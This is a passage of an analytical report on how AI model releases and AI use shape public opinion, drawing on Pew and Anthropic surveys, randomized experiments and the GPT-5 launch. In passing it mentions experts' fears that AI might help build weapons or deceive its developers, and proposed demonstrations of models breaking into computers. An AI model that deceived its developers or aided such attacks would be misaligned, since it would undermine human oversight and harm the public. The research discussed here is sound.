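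ChatGPT may not have caused these differences. In 2022, before it existed, 62 per cent of the people who would later use it already saw more benefits than risks, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The later users were also younger and better educated, and more of them were men. The researchers could adjust for age, education and sex, but not for curiosity about technology, which might lead someone both to try a chatbot and to view medical AI more favourably. In an unweighted version of the analysis, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more than twice as likely to decide that the risks outweighed the benefits. Using a chatbot may lead people to form an opinion without determining what that opinion is.

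The sample was not representative of the general public. Nearly half its members had diabetes, their average age was about 65, and about 6 per cent of the people originally invited agreed to further contact and answered both surveys. The question was also about healthcare, while ChatGPT's users mostly ask it about other things.

The drift towards scepticism is more informative for the debate about release, because it also appeared among people who had never used ChatGPT and was weaker among those who had. The non-users' worries must have come from news, conversation or other technology. More than a year after the launch, only 20 per cent of the sample had tried the chatbot and about as many had never heard of it, so any effect the release had on the sample's opinions was mostly second-hand.

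Recent American polling shows little sign that wider use of AI is gradually settling people's doubts, which it would do if the Danish result held everywhere. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults that June for the Pew Research Center. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, and young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022. The wording differs from the Danish question, so the levels aren't comparable, but people in neither country became more enthusiastic about medical AI as chatbots spread.

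### Concern jumped once, and use kept rising

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
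| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The survey dates make it less clear that the rise in concern was a reaction to ChatGPT. Pew ran its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after the launch, when the chatbot already had more than a million users. Concern had barely changed from the year before. It rose 14 points between then and the summer of 2023, by which time GPT-4 had been released, experts had issued warnings and the news had covered AI for months. On Twitter, too, sceptics joined the conversation weeks after the enthusiasts. If the release did cause the rise in concern, it did so mostly by starting an argument that took months to spread.

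Since then, the share of concerned adults has stayed within two points while the models have improved greatly. If each stronger model had served as a new warning, concern should have kept rising. Habituation would explain the stable share, but so would people making up their minds in 2023 and having no reason to change them. Pew asks respondents to weigh concern against excitement, so people who were already more concerned than excited can't report that they are now much more concerned.

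Younger people did become more concerned. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group since the series began. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent. Since the national figure stayed level, concern among older adults must have held steady or eased slightly. Young adults generally use chatbots more than older adults do, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their growing concern.

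*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults polled in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Among adults without a job, the figure was 49 per cent. Lack of awareness of chatbots is therefore no longer much of a constraint in the United States. Eighteen per cent said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45 per cent expected it to within five years, and 16 per cent thought it would never affect them significantly.

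Other polls from autumn 2026 also found that people take AI seriously but don't like it much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an index of attitudes from more than 7,300 adults was 42 out of 100, which counts as more negative than positive. People expected faster economic growth without the jobs to go with it.

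How much people worry about AI is a poor measure of what they think it can do. A patient may dislike AI diagnosis because she thinks it will be inaccurate, while a clerk who fears for his job usually thinks AI will be able to do it well. Pew's yearly question counts both as "more concerned."

The gap between experts and the public is ambiguous in the same way. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and a separate group of AI experts. The experts were far more positive about AI, including its effect on jobs, although both groups wanted more personal control over it and feared that the government would do too little. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the surveys with Robert Wiblin, whose summary of the interview calls the gap "night and day". Among the public's main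 fears were that AI would erode basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it. Someone with accurate beliefs about the latest model could still have those fears, so releasing more models would not necessarily remove them.

### Whether outsiders underestimate AI

Altman's argument about building in secret for five years is about beliefs that fall behind what AI can do. Testing it requires comparing what outsiders think AI can do with the judgment of people who work on it. Anthropic has done this twice recently. It has access to insiders, but also an obvious interest in the answers.

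In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, including people who don't use AI. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44 per cent thought the same about service and support, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. Even where people thought AI was capable, nearly half wanted none of it in their own work. A developer that saw only this reluctance might easily mistake it for ignorance of what AI can do.

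The closer test came in August 2026, when *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. It asked both groups when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use AI for that task. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

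| Belief | The public | People closer to AI | Is the public's belief outdated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do now (2026) | About the same as Anthropic staff | About the same as the public | Little sign of it, on average |
| Time until AGI (2023) | Median of two years | Researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047 | No, it was too early |
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (2026) | 39% | 91% of Anthropic staff | Probably |
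| AI able to do at least 80% of one's own current work by 2030 (2026) | 5% of workers | Over half of Anthropic staff | For some jobs |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (2026) | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% of Anthropic staff | Mostly a difference in use |

The most surprising result for the idea of a perception overhang is that Anthropic's employees, on average, did not rate today's AI much higher than the public did. They build and use the newest models every day, including, presumably, some not yet released. Several years of releases may have produced the similar ratings, but nobody asked the public these questions before ChatGPT, so we can't tell how large the gap used to be. It was probably large in 2022, judging by the reaction when people could finally try a chatbot.

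Eight tasks are also a coarse measure. Nearly everyone now agrees that AI can write a routine email, and few may have thought it could already do Nobel-level work, so only the tasks in between leave room for a gap. An average can also hide many people whose beliefs are badly out of date if others overestimate AI and balance them out. The one in five who thought in 2023 that AI was already sentient were probably among those overestimating it.

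Anthropic's staff and the public diverged when asked about 2030, partly because of who answered. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of them stand to gain if it does. The company polled its staff internally, and Sacher and colleagues stress that the answers are not its official forecast. The public sample came from an online panel that people sign up for themselves, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. If they had counted the undecided as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share of the public expecting one would have fallen from 39 per cent to between 31 and 34.

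Staff may be biased, but the speed of progress since 2024 makes their view of scientific ability look closer to the truth than the public's. Still, 91 per cent is a lot of agreement about something four years off. The public belief most likely to be outdated in 2026 is therefore about how fast AI is improving. This weakens the argument for release, because a release shows people what a model can do when they try it. To judge the pace, they would have to remember what the last model got wrong and try the same thing again, as people who use AI at work sometimes do. Developers could inform the public about the pace more directly by publishing their own measurements and forecasts, without releasing a model.

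Beliefs about one's own job are harder to judge. Employed Americans estimated, on average, that AI would be able to do 28 per cent of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75 per cent. The company employs many people who write software and analyse data, which current AI does well. A nurse or an electrician who answers 28 per cent may be up to date about her own work, and a model released next month would give her little reason to change her mind. An insurance clerk who gives the same answer is more likely to be underestimating AI, but the published averages don't separate the two cases.

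The figures on time saved compare only people who use AI at work, which removes some of the difference between jobs. But the remaining gap may have more to do with practice and better tools than with belief, which would make it part of the capability overhang. A worker who saves a tenth of her time with a chatbot has an accurate view of what it does for her, even if someone at Anthropic could get far more out of the same model.

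Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI's abilities. They also used an economic model that Anthropic had built to calculate the US growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff. Both are very high by historical standards, so even the public's answers implied an economic transformation that few of them would probably have predicted if asked directly about growth.

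In the second half of September, about a month after the first survey, the pollsters asked 7,613 more adults the same questions. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent, the biggest change in any answer. The economic growth rate implied by the answers had risen only from 5.4 to 5.6 per cent.

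## Experiments on what people learn from using AI or hearing about it

Surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect on beliefs from the effects of other events in 2023. Comparing users with non-users can't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because people who try one may already differ from those who don't. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who uses an AI model or reads about one, then asking everyone the same questions. But most of these experiments take less than an hour, and participants can learn only from what the researchers give them.

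### Three tasks with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) came closest to testing whether using a released model serves as a warning. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults for the study, all of whom already had ChatGPT accounts. The participants rewrote a rude, misspelt email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions on a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then gave their views on AI and on government policy.

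| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Agreed, with ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| AI, software or a robot is likely to take my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
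| I am likely to lose my job within five years for lack of technology skills | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain the two differences about jobs, but not the other four. The effect on seeing AI as a threat to humanity could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. In a plan registered beforehand, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that ChatGPT users would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, using the model reassured people, although most users still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI.

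The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. ChatGPT was good at tidying emails and answering questions about a text, and the best performers in each group earned a bonus, so participants saw the model as something that helped them do well. The three office tasks could not have shown them whether an AI might help someone build a weapon or deceive its developers, the risks that worried the experts that year.

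Participants did not say what they thought AI could do, so the experiment can't show whether using it made their beliefs more accurate. Their answers to an open question about the most important thing in dealing with AI's effects on work give a hint. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more than the others about the limits of current AI, and slightly less about job losses and government help. Paying more attention to AI's limits was reasonable after using a 2023 chatbot, but what people learned about those limits was also the most likely to go out of date.

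People who had used ChatGPT also became more supportive of social policy, even though they were no more worried about their own jobs. Support for government training programmes rose by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits rose by less, and those increases were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people might lose through no fault of their own.

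OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual release would allow time both to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. In this experiment, using the model increased support for helping workers adapt and reduced support for restricting AI. That could help a government build support for retraining, but not for safety rules.

The sample was unusual in that about two-thirds were men and four-fifths had degrees. Participants also had accounts, so they had presumably heard a good deal about ChatGPT, though 23 per cent said they never used it and only 30 per cent used it weekly. Haslberger and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the effect on complete beginners. They asked their questions straight after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the reassurance lasted.

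*Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), a laboratory experiment in which people used ChatGPT in 20-minute sessions, also found that use made them more accepting of AI. Acceptance rose most when people explored the chatbot with some guidance and no practical goal. Exploring also encouraged solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems, and some participants formed uncritical beliefs about what AI would be able to do in future.

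The people who made ChatGPT famous in December 2022 were also mostly exploring when they asked it for rap lyrics and recipes. If the laboratory result applies to them, the launch may have left many people with high expectations of AI and little idea of its dangers. Since 2022, high expectations of AI's abilities have often proved more accurate than low ones. But a person who correctly expected AI to write good software soon could still be wrong to expect it to solve society's problems.

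### Being told about AI

An experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, compared personal experience of AI with information about it. In February 2023, the researchers invited 2,375 American workers to apply for a job rating comments for $3 or a duller-sounding job cataloguing texts for $1. They then told some workers that an algorithm had decided who was suitable for the better job, and told the others that a named member of staff had decided. In fact, they assigned the workers at random, and both jobs involved the same work.

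The job was to read eight comments and rate how positive they were. Some workers read mostly optimistic expert comments about AI, others read mostly pessimistic ones, and a comparison group read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the 1,502 remaining workers whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole.

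Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on these opinions, even among workers it had rejected for the better job. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they evidently noticed the difference.

Workers who had read the optimistic comments were 12 points more likely than the fashion readers to support using AI to decide where to enforce building rules, and those who had read the pessimistic ones were 8 points less likely. Sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading about its benefits, which suggests that people weren't just picking out whatever confirmed their existing views. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole.

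The contact in this experiment was too limited to show whether description teaches people more than contact does. Workers received a message saying that an algorithm had assessed them, but they could not ask it anything or watch it work, so they had no chance to find out what it was capable of. They were more like job applicants whose forms go through screening software than people trying ChatGPT. Only 15 per cent of the sample were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, and the expert comments dated from 2018. The experiment does show that people can form opinions about AI policy from a few paragraphs, and that the opinions can last for days.

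For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults between January and May 2026. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' perceptions of it. Among the 718 people who read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, the wording made almost no difference. Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

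Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in views with how well they fit no change. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for views of AI's social impact and about 37 for views of safety testing. The articles barely affected whether people expected AI to replace human workers, and the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

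Hou and colleagues compared these 97 readers' answers before and after reading, without a comparison group that read something else. They asked the same question about social impact both times, which makes that result fairly convincing. But they asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the questions. They also asked everything in one session, and readers who have just finished a set of alarming articles may feel differently a week later.

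*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift after a talk and discussion at Harvard that March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But the report covers only 89 people who answered both surveys, all of whom had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. An audience with a starting median of 50 per cent also differs greatly from the general public, and the talk might have had less effect on people who already thought the idea absurd.

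Forecasts alone seem to change people's views much less. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read nothing about timing or to read that experts expected AI to take over a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses than later ones. With the three forecast groups combined, reading a forecast slightly raised concern about technological unemployment but had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

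Menon and Zhang ran the experiment in March 2024, when most Americans had already heard a lot about chatbots. Oddly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they suggest that people may have found that date more believable than the nearer ones. If they are right, a developer that only announces that powerful AI is two years away may have trouble convincing anyone, which is a reason to let people see a model. We can infer less about disclosure backed by evidence, because participants read only a prediction, with nothing to help them judge it.

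The policy results are harder to interpret, because other information experiments did change what people wanted. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that workers' beliefs about how likely they are to lose their jobs to automation affect their policy preferences and plans at work. This need not contradict Menon and Zhang, whose forecasts hardly changed what people expected for themselves and so gave them little reason to change their policy preferences.

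Accurate information can also calm people. In surveys of Americans and Germans, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Reading what research suggested about the likely effects made respondents less concerned. It also shifted their demands on government in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work. An informed public may therefore want incompatible policies, and informing people is unlikely to build support for a particular law.

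The subject of a warning also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues, who argued that catastrophic warnings had failed to interest the public in regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people. According to *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a summary of their paper, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A long talk about extinction can persuade people who have come to hear one, as it did the Harvard audience, but most of the public encounters the subject in a headline.

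The only experiment on policymakers measured attention. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes how researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some received expert information, and some received only background on the think tank. The Living Library reports that a story made legislators 30 per cent more likely to click on the material or sign up for a webinar, and that expert information worked about equally well.

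The result shows only that legislators' offices will open an email about AI if it contains something more interesting than an introduction to the sender. Clicks don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or wrote a bill. Still, it suggests that developers with a new model could reach some legislators directly, well before the public can use the model.

None of these experiments gave one group a chatbot and another group a description of the same chatbot, then asked both what AI can do. That comparison would most directly test whether the public needs a release in order to learn. The existing experiments show that using AI and getting information about it can each change attitudes by several points in an hour or less, but not which gives people a more accurate picture of AI.

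### Why concern rose while users became calmer

Concern about AI rose in the surveys in the months after ChatGPT came out, even though the British experiment suggests that using ChatGPT reassures people. The simplest explanation is that few people had tried it. When YouGov was looking for participants in April and May 2023, it asked 34,211 people whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and only about 18 per cent had.

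If using AI had made every one of those people 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, the share of the whole public who saw a threat would have fallen by less than 2 points. If news coverage then made everyone 3 points more likely to see a threat, the overall share would have ended up higher than before, even though users remained less worried than non-users.

Random assignment also cancels out the effect of the news by design. By July 2023, people in both groups had lived through nearly eight months of headlines about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and human extinction, so any effect of the headlines disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Haslberger and colleagues could therefore measure what a session with ChatGPT adds for someone in a country that already knows about it, but not how the launch affected the country.

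A public launch also changes what other people do. A teacher may find a chatbot handy for rewriting an email but worry that all her pupils have it too. A translator may like the tool but fear what his clients will do with it. In the experiment, participants worked alone with ChatGPT on an assigned task, so they had little reason to worry about how others would use it. Their greater support for retraining suggests that some of them thought about other people anyway.

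The history of 2022 and 2023 fits this explanation. On Twitter, sceptics joined the conversation about ChatGPT later than enthusiasts, and in Denmark people who never used it became more sceptical about medical AI. Many people seem to have heard about the risks through the public debate that followed the release. This weakens the claim that using a model teaches people about its risks. But a popular product may still get people to pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have ignored, as most seem to have ignored Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, and that would be a different reason to release models early.

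That defence is a problem for anyone who wants people to learn from experience, because it means that what they learn depends on who explains it. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, optimistic comments made people more favourable to AI and pessimistic comments made them less so, and both sceptics and supporters could be persuaded. Many of the best-informed accounts of new models are published by developers, who have products to sell.

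### What stronger models might change

Most participants in the British experiment presumably used GPT-3.5, since free ChatGPT accounts offered that model in July 2023. Haslberger's university, the University of St.Gallen, describes the study in *Does AI change what people expect from government*, which warns that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more. The researchers plan to investigate this in later work.

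Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent, with an average of 25 per cent among those who used it at work and 18 per cent among those who didn't. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week went with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher, even after adjusting for age, education and broad occupation.

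They think that using AI teaches workers that it can do their jobs. In their sample, the more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, technology design and mathematics, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing (49 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of the more fearful). Haslberger and colleagues gave their participants work with emails and texts, the kind of use associated with less fear. A software developer who spent the same half-hour watching a model finish a program she would normally write herself might have been much less reassured.

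No experimenter assigned these workers to use AI, though, so using it may not have caused their fear. Companies in trouble may push their staff to use AI while also planning to cut jobs, and workers who already feel threatened may practise with it to keep up. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically clear fall in job advertisements or rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, so the workers were not simply reporting what had already happened around them. They could have been forecasting correctly or generalizing too far from a few impressive results.

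Surveys of other groups don't show the same pattern. According to Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025), young Americans who used AI were more optimistic about their careers than those who did not, although 55 per cent of all respondents saw AI as a threat to their careers. The study did not determine whether using AI changes attitudes. Students and new graduates may mostly use AI for tasks where it feels like help, and they have less of a job to lose. Both findings could also be right if light use reassures people and heavy use at work unsettles them.

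In a newer experiment, *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows chatbot users live warnings about risks. The warnings made users more cautious about individual answers and less likely to think them correct, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed about the same. One possible reason is that when no warning appeared, people assumed the answer was safe. This matters for early release because even explicit warnings in a product may teach people how to use that product but very little about AI in general.

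Other researchers are now testing how information about AI affects people who have lived with stronger chatbots for several years. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that ran in June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions to see how the videos affected their expectations about work, their support for regulating AI and whether they signed up for training. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, another registered trial, compares different types of information about AI and includes questions on global cooperation. Both trials focus on information, so neither would repeat the 2023 comparison between using a model and not using one.

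The experiments described here also don't test demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which safety researchers sometimes propose as a way to convince governments. Watching a model break into a computer is different from reading that AI might become dangerous, and might well persuade someone who doubts that AI can do this. It would be less likely to persuade someone who accepts that AI can do it but doubts that anybody would let it, or that an AI would act that way outside a staged test.

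## When a release misleads: GPT-5 and everyday use

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it was the best model available to the public on several broad measures. Yet many people concluded from it that AI had nearly stopped improving. The argument for early release assumes that a launch makes people's beliefs more accurate, but after this one many people's beliefs seem to have become less accurate.

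### What people expected and what they got

Altman had promised "a legitimate Ph.D.-level expert in anything", according to The Week's *GPT-5*. The name also raised expectations. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computing power in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The step to GPT-5 did not bring a similar increase. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes him to explain why nobody should have expected a comparable leap, but the public couldn't have known this from the name.

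GPT-5 was several models joined by a router, a program that chose which one answered each question. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI removed every other model from ChatGPT without notice, and the router failed immediately. People could therefore get a poor answer from a weak model and reasonably blame GPT-5 as a whole. Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, some from people whose work routines had depended on an older model (Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). OpenAI brought the earlier models back for paying users, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

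### How Washington and the press took it

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). He said doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind, but that five American companies were instead competing closely, with models that scored about the same. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

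Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* treated this as a sign of damage. It argued that iterative deployment had worked until then, and that policymakers would be having a very different conversation about AI without GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering. It warned that GPT-5 might have undone much of that, and that the biggest harm could be giving people like Sacks "a false sense of security".

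*David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reproduces Sacks's full post, which is a weaker example than Transformer suggests. He never named GPT-5, and he said AI progress was strong. He dismissed the idea of a sudden take-off, but his evidence doesn't rule one out, because five companies can have similar scores while all of them improve very fast. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 launched, so the launch can't have shaped it. The launch more likely gave Sacks a new argument for a position he already held. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further in the following weeks and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

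Other people also lowered their expectations, or at least their rhetoric. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years. By late August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suspected that Altman was trying to avoid regulation. In the *New Yorker* article *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether today's AI might be about as good as it would get for a while.

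Some commentators who were disappointed by GPT-5 still wanted more regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), an opinion piece, took GPT-5 as proof that AI progress had plateaued, but still demanded stronger laws because the rollout had shown how much people depended on one careless supplier. A columnist in The Irish Times also wanted more oversight, noting that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were effectively taking part in a live test.

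### Progress before and after the launch

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of its tasks involve software. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had reached 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July, had reached 1 hour 50 minutes.

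Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Both gains fit the long-term trend.

The institute's Capabilities Index shows no sign of a slowdown either. The best public score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months between the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, and GPT-5. It rose another 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, almost exactly the same pace.

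GPT-5 did give careful observers a reason to revise their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had thought it plausible that models would handle eight-hour tasks by the time it was released. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that AI would probably not automate its own research before 2028 without a breakthrough. He still thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 previously (*LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025)). People who had expected a revolution in 2025 were right to become less confident of it, but it was a mistake to conclude that progress had stalled.

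Test scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR itself found that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote code that worked but needed tidying before anyone could use it, as Transformer reported in the same issue that criticized Sacks. So some of the public's indifference was a fair judgment of the product.

### Gains that most people don't see

The largest improvements since GPT-5 have come in work that few people do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* compares the model's scores with the best that any model had reached by November 2026.

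| Test | What it involves | GPT-5 | Best by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 22% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | 10% | 96% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 25% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 74% | 83% |

A person who uses a chatbot to look up a recipe or soften an email would learn nothing from these gains. Chatbots already did those jobs well enough in 2023, and newer models do them only slightly better. ChatGPT was useful for work that millions of people do, whereas solving research mathematics impresses mainly mathematicians.

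Frequent releases also make progress harder to notice. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, but the lead then changed hands 17 times, and a typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, Nathan Lambert argued that progress had felt slower because each step was smaller. Altman had suggested smaller steps to Fridman in 2024 as a way to avoid shocks. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, but only three points higher than o3, which was released in April 2025. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by calling o3 GPT-5.

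People who had never tried o3 had more to gain, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, called GPT-5 "a giant leap for normal people" (Wildeford, in *GPT-5*). The router would send some of their harder questions to a reasoning model without being asked. But the router broke on the first day, and in December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users to reasoning automatically, as Gizmodo reported. They could still select it from a menu, but few probably did, since, according to The Decoder, users had largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher.

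### Free, paid and strongest

Most people therefore judge AI by the default model of a free product. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls that May's default "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". Instant scored 143.6 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released twelve days earlier, scored 161.7. The best public model had passed Instant's score in March 2025, so by this measure the free default was more than a year behind the best public models at release.

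In August 2026, OpenAI gave free accounts unlimited text chats but only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family (Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026)). Luna scores 156.2 on the index, nearly 13 points above Instant and level with the best public model of February 2026, although The Decoder described the change as more chats with a weaker model. That score may overstate what free users see, because they have to press a "Think" button to give Luna more time on a question. Still, their model probably improved by several months' worth of progress in one week, without a memorable launch.

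The gap has since widened again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 is for paying customers, and free users get Luna even when they press "Think". By November the highest score on the index was 173, about 17 points above Luna's. So a company can release its strongest models and still leave most of the public with an impression several months old. This makes commercial sense because the strongest models cost more to run, but it weakens the claim that release keeps the public informed. A voter who uses ChatGPT every day may never have used the model that legislators are arguing about.

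Axios' September 2026 column *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a typical mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches models improve rapidly all day and discusses with colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. She also sees some models weeks before the public does.

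The contrast is more about use than belief, since the public and Anthropic's staff gave today's AI similar ratings in the survey by Sacher and colleagues. The manager may well know that AI can write software but have no software to write. But he can't see from his own work how fast AI is improving, and GPT-5 seems to have given people like him the impression that progress had slowed.

### Timing and presentation

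*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compares how Reddit users received GPT-5 and other models, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about the AI it mentioned, and the study then compared equal periods before and after each release.

| Release | Change in positive posts (points) | Change in negative posts (points) | Score on the Epoch index |
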